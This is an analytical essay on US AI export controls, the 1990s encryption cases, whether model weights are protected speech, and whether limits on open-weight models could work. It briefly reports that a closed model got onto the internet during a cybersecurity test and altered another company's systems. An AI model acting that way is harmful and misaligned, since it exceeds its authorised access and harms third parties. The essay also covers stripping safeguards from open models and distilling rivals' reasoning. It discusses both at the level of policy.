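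The legal provisions that Lutnick cited raised further problems. One concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, but Lutnick had applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The other, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better, but the government must still identify an export to control. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could have taken the more regular route of defining the technical features that concerned it and publishing a control in the EAR category reserved for new items, so that every developer would know whether the control applied to it.

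Commerce withdrew the June order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left the company with little to litigate, much as the 2000 rules had left Bernstein. The order might have survived in court, but the old advisory opinions and the text of the deemed-export rule both favored the company, and the government never had to reconcile the order with them.

### The encryption precedent in June 2026

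The order revived interest in the encryption cases. EFF repeated the argument that code is speech. It also complained that officials had acted alone and without clear standards, and had left other models with similar hacking abilities uncontrolled. The old cases give solid support to that complaint. The Ninth Circuit based its withdrawn opinion on officials' unlimited discretion, and Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no criteria it could have met in advance. But EFF accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation.

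William Reinsch ran export controls at the Commerce Department during the encryption dispute. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the think tank CSIS, he lists encryption, night-vision equipment, satellites and semiconductors as technologies where strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives.

Reinsch did not conclude that the government should stop controlling AI. Too little control can also do harm, and Reinsch thought that leaks mattered more in 2026 than they once had, because China was close behind and could make good use of them. Reinsch expected neither strict controls nor technical fixes to work for long, and advised the United States to "run faster". Reinsch's warning about the encryption controls carries some weight because Reinsch had more reason than most to defend them. Still, Reinsch asserts the history in a single sentence, and the evidence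 from the 1990s is that foreign companies won business in specialist products much sooner than in ordinary office software.

The Anthropic episode tests only part of the comparison with encryption. It shows again that a control aimed at foreigners can hurt Americans, and that officials may act on evidence the public cannot check. It offers almost no evidence about whether export controls can keep software from spreading. Anthropic was able to carry out the order within hours and turn the models back on when the government changed its mind, which Phil Zimmermann could not have done with PGP, nor Moonshot with Kimi K3.

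The government also could not easily have sent such a letter about a published model, because the EAR exclude software that its maker has made public. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exclusion because so many people used Fable, but the exclusion fits weights that anyone can download far better than a service whose weights the company keeps.

### Open weights and the unpublished review

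After the Anthropic dispute, the administration turned to the voluntary reviews that the June executive order had called for. On August 4, 2026, officials showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Forlini (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

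Most of what is known about the treatment of open weights therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They agree that the framework left out open models, but the decision may not have been final. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

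The exclusion may help open developers more than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the reviews are voluntary in name only. After June, a developer of a closed model had good reason to fear receiving its own letter if it refused a review. Open developers apparently faced neither the review nor the implied threat, so smaller American companies that publish their weights had one less obstacle to catching up with the leaders.

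*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the government should test open models like any others, but not ban them as a class. In MacCarthy's best example, a contractor's mistake in setting up a cybersecurity test let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported terms, the review would cover Muse Spark 1.1 but not its open successor, which is harder to control.

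Reviewers could test an open model by removing its safeguards and measuring what it can do without them. For an open model, this is more important than testing the safeguards themselves, which critics usually call pointless because users can remove them. It is useful only before release, while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. It is also a simpler answer to the critics than MacCarthy's, which is that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning or distilling it. MacCarthy's answer is only partly convincing, because a closed developer can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer or cut the customer off.

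### Chinese models after Kimi K3

The August framework had no hold over the open models that worried Washington most. A voluntary American review depends on the developer's cooperation, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". (Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

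After Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, officials had also discussed trade restrictions on Moonshot and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. One motive was the accusation that Chinese developers had distilled American closed models. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led a campaign against restrictions, and MacCarthy partly credits that campaign for keeping open models out of the review.

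Most of these ideas are not export controls in the ordinary sense, because Kimi K3 was made in China and an American who downloads it is importing it. The encryption rules offer little precedent for restrictions on importing foreign models, since they never stopped Americans from using foreign programs. The nearest existing power may be an emergency order on foreign technology that presidents have used against imports. The Harvard Law Review essay rejected the order as a basis for the Anthropic letter because it is aimed at products from foreign adversaries, but that aim would make the order a better fit for a Chinese model.

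The government could also add a Chinese developer, such as Moonshot, to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Americans need a license to supply controlled goods to the foreign organizations on the list, so Moonshot could find it harder to buy American chips for its next model. The listing alone would not forbid Americans to use the model Moonshot had already published.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by the middle of October the administration had put no Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the subject. The response so far consisted of bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defenses by the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation because such edits could help a rival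 extract the model's reasoning.

In September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls could still reduce the risks of open models if the government applied them at the right points in the supply chain. The next major export rule came on November 16, when Commerce tightened controls on selling advanced AI chips to data centers that rent out computing power. It restricts sales to those in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says the rule aims to limit remote use of American chips and servers, which Chinese developers could otherwise rent abroad to train models they lack the chips to train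 at home.

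## Whether model weights are protected speech

The encryption cases concerned source code, which people write for other people to read. Nobody reads a model's weights as text, so a developer who wants to publish them cannot simply rely on those cases. In late October, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still described it as unclear whether weights are speech.

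### Code that people read and numbers that they don't

In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public how the federal government should treat powerful open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, joined by prominent academics and digital-rights groups, warned in reply that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights raised First Amendment problems and would "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". They cited the cases on source code.

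Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answered by setting the source code for a toy model beside its weights. Here is a similar pair, with invented numbers:

```
def neuron(inputs, weights, start):
    total = start
    for x, w in zip(inputs, weights):
        total = total + x * w
    return max(0, total)
```

```
0.0213, -0.4471, 0.1186, 0.9032, -0.2750, 0.6617, ...
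```

A programmer can see that the code multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a starting value, and returns zero if the total is negative. The same programmer could not even tell from the list of numbers whether the model writes poetry or predicts house prices. Real models have billions of weights, and reading ten billion of them at one a second would take more than 300 years.

Rozenshtein concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Scientists explain their ideas to each other in papers and source code, but not in raw weights. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes the weights. They argue that conduct counts as expression only if someone means to convey a particular message and the audience would probably understand it.

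### Weights as data and as editorial choices

One reply is that weights are scientific data. The output of a DNA sequencer is just as hard to read, yet many people would expect the First Amendment to protect a biologist who publishes it. Rozenshtein agrees that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, but argues that people mostly use them to run a model, not to learn about the world.

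Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes the program that runs a model, which consists of instructions, from the weights, which are data. Courts often let governments regulate instructions because of their practical effects. A language model's weights, however, represent patterns in a large body of human writing. If that writing is speech, Paradis sees no reason why turning it into numbers should remove its protection, since a digital photograph is also a list of numbers that nobody can read until software decodes it.

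The photograph is a good answer to the claim that unreadable files can't be speech. So is music, which the Supreme Court protects even though a tune has no literal meaning. But decoding a photograph recovers the picture the photographer took, whereas a language model doesn't decode to any particular text. It generates text in response to users' prompts, sometimes with ideas that neither its developer nor the user had considered. Paradis concedes that a model is far more abstract than an ordinary compressed file, but argues that existing law gives no reason for this to matter.

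Rozenshtein calls weights instructions and Paradis calls them data, but both describe the same file. A judge who chose either label would still have to ask what people use the file for.

Paradis also relies on developers' choices. *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, concerned state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said that expression can include "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others", and Paradis argues that a developer who selects training texts does much the same. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and the difference would reflect the developers' judgment.

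*Expressive Software Development* (Silva 2026) makes a related argument about ordinary software. Programmers now assemble much of an application from components that other people wrote, often in a compiled form that nobody can read. Silva suggests that courts might treat the choice of components as editorial expression, which would help AI developers because it would no longer matter whether people can read the file. But Silva focuses mainly on laws that force developers to include particular features, and expects that the theory could block so much software regulation that the Supreme Court might have to narrow it.

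The editorial argument is strongest against laws that target a developer's opinions. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law that barred AI systems from criticizing the government. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a First Amendment problem in regulating what companies write in the documents that set out their models' values. The argument is much weaker against a law about models that can help someone make a dangerous virus, because the developer of such a model usually didn't choose its training texts to make a point about viruses.

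### The rights of users

Users may have a better claim than developers. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, and it can do so even when the speaker has no First Amendment rights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's observation that courts have protected speech by foreign propagandists for the benefit of American listeners. An American who wanted to download a Chinese model could rely on the same principle.

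Rozenshtein accepts part of this. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody can read its object code, and a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. But most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. That answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to chat, but less satisfying for a hospital that can't send patients' records to another company's servers, or for a researcher who needs to modify the model. A court would probably ask how much these users would lose if they could still get older open models or closed ones.

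Users' rights also depend on whether a model's answers are speech. One of the first judges to consider this was not convinced that they are. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) objects that if they are not, the government could dictate what chatbots say. That is a serious danger, but protecting the answers would not necessarily give anyone a right to publish the weights. Three Lawfare contributors compare AI systems to tools for expression, which receive some protection, but less than speech itself.

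### Can experts read weights?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. They may run it on many texts, record which internal patterns appear with which subjects, and then alter a pattern to see how the model's answers change. Their work suggests a reply to Rozenshtein, because weights that experts can partly interpret look a little more like source code.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that a team of leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin to understand a medium-sized model. Better methods will weaken that objection to treating weights as speech, but not the more basic one that people can learn from many things that aren't speech. Orin Kerr pointed out in 2000 that an expert can learn a lot from a padlock. Bernstein wrote Snuffle to communicate an idea to other cryptographers, whereas interpretability researchers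 mostly find things in weights that nobody put there to inform them.

Publishers who release weights for research have a stronger case. Suppose a university team finds the pattern that makes a model give deceptive answers, and posts the weights so that other researchers can check the result, which they could not do from the paper alone. In the withdrawn Bernstein opinion, the judges valued source code partly because it helped cryptographers test and review each other's ideas, and the team could make the same argument about its weights. That argument would help a company much less if it posted the same file mainly for customers to run.

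### The files for printing guns

The most important recent decision on computer code concerned files for making guns with a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including those for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The company and a gun-rights group challenged the law, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2023. The judge invited them to add more detail about the files, but they appealed instead, according to the ruling attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

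On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal. It agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but said courts cannot assume that it does, because code also makes machines do things. People who want protection must show that the law restricts a use of their code that expresses or communicates ideas.

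The Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score in Junger's case. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use, whereas some programs do nothing but operate a machine. The judges warned that if all code were automatically protected, people could raise free-speech objections to laws against spreading ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. They also rejected the argument that the First Amendment covers the files simply because they contain information. Courts have refused to protect navigation charts on that basis, treating them as technical tools.

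The judges listed five things to consider. The table applies them to Snuffle and to the weights of a commercial chatbot.

| Question | Snuffle's source code | Weights of a commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Source code | Numbers that people can't read directly |
| How do people use it? | Cryptographers study and test it | Most users run it, and some researchers study it |
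| Who is communicating with whom? | A programmer with other programmers | A company supplies a file for users' computers |
| What is it for? | Explaining an idea and encrypting messages | Answering questions and carrying out tasks |
| What does it communicate? | How to build encryption from a hash function | No single message, though it reflects choices made in training |

The gun case failed for a more basic reason. The complaint mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator and AR-15 magazines without explaining what was in them. Some might have been histories of the weapons, which the law did not restrict. The plaintiffs said every file had scientific, artistic and political value, but the court dismissed this as a bare assertion. The plaintiffs also described some files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. The judges quoted that description and still found the complaint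 inadequate, so a developer would probably need to do more than describe model weights as data.

A well-prepared AI company could avoid those mistakes by describing its weights precisely and having researchers explain what they learn from them. The Third Circuit left open whether the First Amendment covers gun files and, if it does, whether New Jersey's law would survive.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is true in that the Third Circuit had not decided the question before, but the ruling makes protection harder to get than the Sixth Circuit's decision for Junger did. Two weeks later, a federal judge in Florida found the five-part test persuasive and denied temporary relief in another case because the pleadings had too few facts to apply it.

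Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on August 10, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argues that judges should first recognize code that communicates information as speech, and consider what the code does only when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The petition correctly describes the disagreement with the Sixth Circuit as clear, since the Third Circuit rejected that court's reasoning by name. Its claim of a wider consensus is weaker, because it cites a District of Columbia case in which the government had conceded the point.

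New Jersey initially chose not to respond to the petition, but the Supreme Court asked it to. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision as of December 2. The request for a response means that the justices did not reject the case immediately, but they may still decline it. The petition also asks them to resolve a long dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey. The justices might prefer a free-speech case with a fuller account of what the code contains.

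### How a judge would approach a ban

Suppose Congress made it illegal to publish the weights of any model that could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A developer who challenged the law would take a judge through four questions:

1. Is publishing the weights speech? If it isn't, and the law doesn't burden users' speech either, the First Amendment claim fails.
2. Does the law target what the weights express, or what they can do?
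3. Which test applies? Laws aimed at content usually face strict scrutiny, and laws aimed at function usually face intermediate scrutiny.
4. Does the law have an important enough purpose, and restrict little enough speech, to pass that test?

A court can skip the first question if the government would win anyway, as Judge Richey did in Karn's case. The government can also concede it, as it did in the District of Columbia case, which concerned code for getting around copy protection. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the part of that opinion that sets out the steps.

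The second question is harder for AI than it was for encryption or DVDs. DeCSS, the program in Corley's case, removed the encryption from a DVD without teaching the user anything. A model may help someone make a virus by explaining the method in English. To apply the ban, officials would have to ask the model questions and judge whether its answers taught too much. A developer could reasonably argue that this regulates content. Officials would have an easier case against a model that breaks into computers by itself, because the harm would not depend on anyone reading its answers.

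The government would have a good reply even in the biology case. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein note that the First Amendment allows restrictions on some very dangerous speech, including speech that materially helps foreign terrorists. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for laws on model weights, also thinks Congress could forbid AI systems to produce instructions for crimes such as making illegal drugs.

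Congress could avoid examining a model's answers by using a threshold such as the 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in the AI Diffusion Rule. A count of operations doesn't depend on a model's subject or viewpoint, so most judges would probably see it as neutral. Paradis disagrees and compares limits on a model's size to limits on the resolution of a photograph. A test of dangerous abilities would fit the government's purpose better than a count, but would look more like a rule about content.

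A ban on Chinese weights would raise a different problem. Ward and Loftus (2026) point out in *Supreme Court 2025* that the Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld the law on foreign-owned platforms that was aimed at TikTok. The government's concerns included the data the app collected about Americans. That concern would not carry over to Kimi K3, because someone who runs it on an American computer need not send anything to Moonshot. The government would need evidence of some other danger, such as hidden flaws in the model.

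### The government's winning record

Langvardt (2023) examined how courts had ruled on computer code since Junger's case in 2000. Judges often agreed that code could be speech, but usually applied intermediate scrutiny because the laws at issue regulated what the code did. The government had "never once failed to clear the bar" in those cases.

Most of the decisions concerned software for getting around copy protection or files for printing guns. The case closest to an AI export control was a 2008 case against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software to Iran. A federal judge in Arizona accepted that source code is speech but let the prosecution continue, reasoning that the export control would pass intermediate scrutiny because it was based on the software's function. Lawyers defending a control on model weights would surely cite that ruling, although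 other judges would not have to follow it.

The record is impressive, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily:

- The count stops in 2023. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling does not extend it, because the judges never reached the question of scrutiny.
- Langvardt left out cases that ended on a motion to dismiss. In one of them, software developers had persuaded a judge that their free-speech claim was plausible, but they apparently dropped the case.
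- Two of the gun cases on the list were requests for temporary relief, in which judges predicted who would probably win.
- Most of the software had a narrow purpose, such as unlocking DVDs. A large language model has thousands of lawful uses, so banning it would restrict far more.

Judges may also demand better evidence than they used to. Valeska (2026) finds that federal courts increasingly ask whether evidence in the record supports a speech restriction and whether a less intrusive rule would work. The government might struggle to meet that test if it asked a court to trust secret assessments, as officials did during the encryption dispute.

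These reservations make a government victory less certain, but the government would still most likely win a challenge to a well-drafted law on demonstrably dangerous models. Such a law would serve an important purpose, and developers would have to explain why publishing weights deserves more protection than publishing source code has received. The government would have a harder time defending a ban on all open weights, which would also cover small translation models and university experiments.

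### Licenses that could survive in court

A law that passes intermediate scrutiny can still be struck down because of how officials enforce it. Bernstein won in 1999 because the licensing procedure lacked clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review. A licensing system for model weights could include all three.

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any such licensing system, even though the legal status of weights is uncertain. This is sensible because the protections would give the system a good chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech, and would still give developers clearer rules and a way to correct mistakes if it decided they are not. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic included no such protections.

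Mark and Scher are more confident that the government could require licenses. They consider a system in which developers need approval to train a powerful model, publish its weights or sell access to it, much as aircraft makers need approval for a new design. They think the First Amendment probably protects the programs used to train and run models but not the weights. Even if it protects weights, they expect courts to allow licensing as an "administrative prior restraint" if the system has adequate safeguards.

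In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected speech, and the Second Circuit later extended protection to it in Corley. The paper, which compares weights to object code, wrongly says that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code.

Calling a licensing system "administrative" also does little to protect it. The encryption rules were administrative too, and the judges still ruled against them. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on advanced AI. The institute's own summary, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), calls the analysis a starting point and acknowledges the subject is outside its team's expertise.

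Mark and Scher are more cautious about proposals to classify AI research as secret. Stopping a scientist from publishing a paper is the kind of prior restraint that courts distrust most. They also doubt that an agency could impose licensing without a new law from Congress, and worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

Combined with the defects in the encryption rules, this suggests several features for a licensing law:

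- **Published criteria.** The law would specify which abilities require a license and how the agency will test for them.
- **A deadline.** The agency would have to decide within a fixed number of days.
- **Quick access to a judge.** A developer could challenge a refusal promptly, and the agency would have to prove that the model was dangerous.
- **Room for research.** Papers and source code would need no license, and scientists could apply for controlled access to restricted weights.

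Clear criteria would be the hardest to write. In the gun case, the plaintiffs argued that New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to print a gun was too vague, because a file useful to one programmer may be useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed, since the law covered a narrow type of file and a court could determine whether that file could program a printer. Whether a model gives "substantial help" with a biological weapon depends much more on the user. A law could instead set a test in advance, such as comparing how well people with basic biology training perform harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model.

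The deadline would create a different problem. If the agency's silence counted as approval after 30 days, as it did for most sales under the encryption rules of 2000, developers would be safe from endless delay, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model be published by default. If silence counted as refusal, officials could block publication indefinitely without giving a reason. A compromise would be to let the agency ask a judge for more time before the deadline expired. The weights would stay private for a few more weeks, and the agency would have to explain why it needed the extra time.

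## Whether controls on open weights could hold

A licensing law that survives in court can still fail in practice, as the encryption rules did when volunteers in Europe scanned the books of PGP code. Whether a control on model weights would work better depends on who can make a leading model, who is willing to publish it, whether anyone can stop copies from spreading, and who can run them.

| | Strong cipher, 1990s | Leading open-weight model, late 2026 |
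|---|---|---|
| Who can create it? | Any competent programmer with the published description | A few companies with thousands of advanced chips |
| Who will publish it? | Volunteers, academics and companies in dozens of countries | A handful of companies, mostly Chinese |
| Can anyone stop the copies? | No | No, once the weights are public |
| Who can run it? | Anyone with an office computer | At full size, organizations that own or rent dozens of chips |

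Encryption software and open-weight models are nearly identical when it comes to copying, but they differ a great deal on the other three points. People who say that controls on software always fail are usually thinking of copying.

### What it costs to make and run

In 1995 a programmer could write a Triple DES program from the published standard, and it would run on a computer the user already owned. If the work took two weeks, including testing, and the programmer earned $2,000 a week, the program would have cost $4,000 to make.

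The cost of training the model can be estimated from the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations per second would need about 28 million hours to do this, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computation would cost $56 million. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at 40% of full speed the cost would be about $140 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add more. The assumed prices could be off several-fold, but even the lower figure is 14,000 times the cost of the cipher.

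Copying a finished model takes little time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of the decision to release or withhold an AI system. At one byte per weight, the whole file can be downloaded in a little over six hours on a fast office connection of one gigabit per second.

Running it is harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations for AI. At the same assumed rent, 64 would cost $128 an hour, or $1.1 million for a year of continuous use. A university or a criminal gang could afford to rent them for an afternoon, but nobody can run the full model on a laptop. Commey remarks that "downloadable" is still far from "usable" for people without such equipment.

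Most users can avoid the problem by paying a hosting company that has the chips. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the price of a long simulated cyberattack in which a model read and wrote 100 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). The estimate was $46 for the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models.

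Smaller models also catch up with last year's large ones. The smaller of the two open models that OpenAI released in 2025 needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less before (*Open-weight models*). So most people lack the hardware to run the newest open models, but they can soon run smaller models that are as capable.

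### How far open models trail

If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, a control that keeps closed weights secret can delay the spread of an ability by only that long. Several groups have measured the gap, and their results depend on what they tested.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many standard tests into one score. For each open model, it identifies the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model came out.

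A lag measured this way is based on past releases, so it doesn't show how long open developers will need to match the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Raschka also notes that the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Epoch AI measures models' cybersecurity skills with a version of its general index built from hacking and security tests. The best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, which scored 162. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

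In its own tests, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks and also put them into simulated company networks to see how far they could get without help. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and in the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and its networks have no active defenders.

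| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |

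AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measure open models were catching up. Epoch's longer figure in October doesn't necessarily mean that they fell further behind, because the two groups use different tests. But two closed models made unusually large advances in hacking ability in April, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match those advances.

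The true gap may also be somewhat larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and developers of open models may have done so more.

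Encryption had no comparable gap. A correct foreign implementation of a published cipher was as strong as an American one from the start, so export controls could not give American users even a temporary lead in strength.

### Four Chinese companies

Capable open models are available from abroad, but from far fewer countries than encryption products were. Hoffman's team counted encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as leading examples, and all four come from Chinese companies.

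One reason is that few countries have enough chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Another is that most companies with enough chips would rather sell access than give the weights away. People in Australia and Norway wrote free encryption software in their evenings, whereas a company that publishes a leading model gives away something that may have cost more than $100 million. It may still do so to win users or undercut a rival's product, but it can stop when those business reasons change.

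An American ban on publishing weights would be easy to enforce against American developers because they are large companies with offices and bank accounts in the country, but it would achieve little by itself. If such a ban had been in force on December 3, the public could not have downloaded Amazon Ergo but could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a better model.

Beijing could do more to slow the open models, and it has begun to consider doing so. On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their list of controlled technologies and asked for comments. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the revision would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26. Of these 40, 23 concern AI. Officials called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

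The leading general-purpose models are a main target of China's proposed AI export controls, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding security flaws. GLM-5.3, which leads the open models in cybersecurity, might then be harder to publish than a model without those skills.

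AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models that contain restricted technology and run outside China, but not foreigners' use of a model through an API. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did nearly the reverse by cutting off foreigners who used a model online and never received its weights. Much would depend on whether Chinese officials treat posting weights on a public website as an export. The Commerce Department faced the same choice with encryption software in 1996 and decided that posting it on a public website was an export.

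It isn't clear that Beijing wants to stop the releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for "security and controllability". Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. After the draft appeared, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, described it as a sign of a potential shift. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

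The last reading seems the most likely. Free models have won Chinese companies users worldwide, and a license requirement would drive some of those users to competitors. American software companies made the same complaint in the 1990s. But a government can keep such a power in reserve and use it on one model at a time.

If Beijing did stop all new releases, the copies already in circulation would keep working but slowly fall behind, and the best new open models would come from elsewhere. By Raschka's figures, losing Kimi K3.1 Pro would have left Ergo in the lead on December 3 and lengthened the lag from three months to six. The delay would be real, but new open models would keep appearing as long as Amazon and other American companies kept publishing. If both governments restricted publication, most of the leading suppliers would be cut off. Washington could not cut off the supply of encryption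 this way, because even 33 cooperating countries could not control what volunteers posted online.

### Chips, hosts and use out of sight

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Given the costs of training and running a model, two likely chokepoints are the chips that developers need to build the next model and the data centers where most people run the current one.

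Controls on chips can slow a Chinese developer down before it has trained a model, but they can't stop it from publishing one it has already trained. Their record so far is mixed. China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022, yet Moonshot, a Chinese company, was only three months behind the leaders in December 2026. The controls may have kept Moonshot from catching up or publishing sooner, though nobody can observe what it would have done with more chips.

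Chips are also easier to stop at a border than files are, though smugglers get some through. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in the eight months to May 2025, before the Justice Department broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to do the 28 million hours of work in the training example above in about seven months. But smuggled chips have to be physically shipped, with false paperwork that investigators can find, while someone who emailed PGP to Norway left much less evidence.

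Washington could also forbid American data centers to host a particular model, or require them to check who is using it. That would affect the many customers who can't run Kimi K3 themselves, but it would not reach the many hosts abroad. A 2024 count that Gomes cites found public cloud services with suitable chips in 30 countries. Of the regions where cloud companies offered such chips, 49 were in China and the United States and 52 were in other countries.

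Gomes doubts that restricting access makes anyone safer unless people have a supervised alternative. Gomes argues that people who lose legal access will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can watch for misuse. Countries that can't train their own models would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. As evidence, Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organizations had banned.

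The survey shows that people ignore inconvenient rules, but it is less informative about open weights. When an employee secretly uses a public chatbot, the company that provides it can still see the requests. Use of an open model on a private machine is already hidden, whether or not the law allows it.

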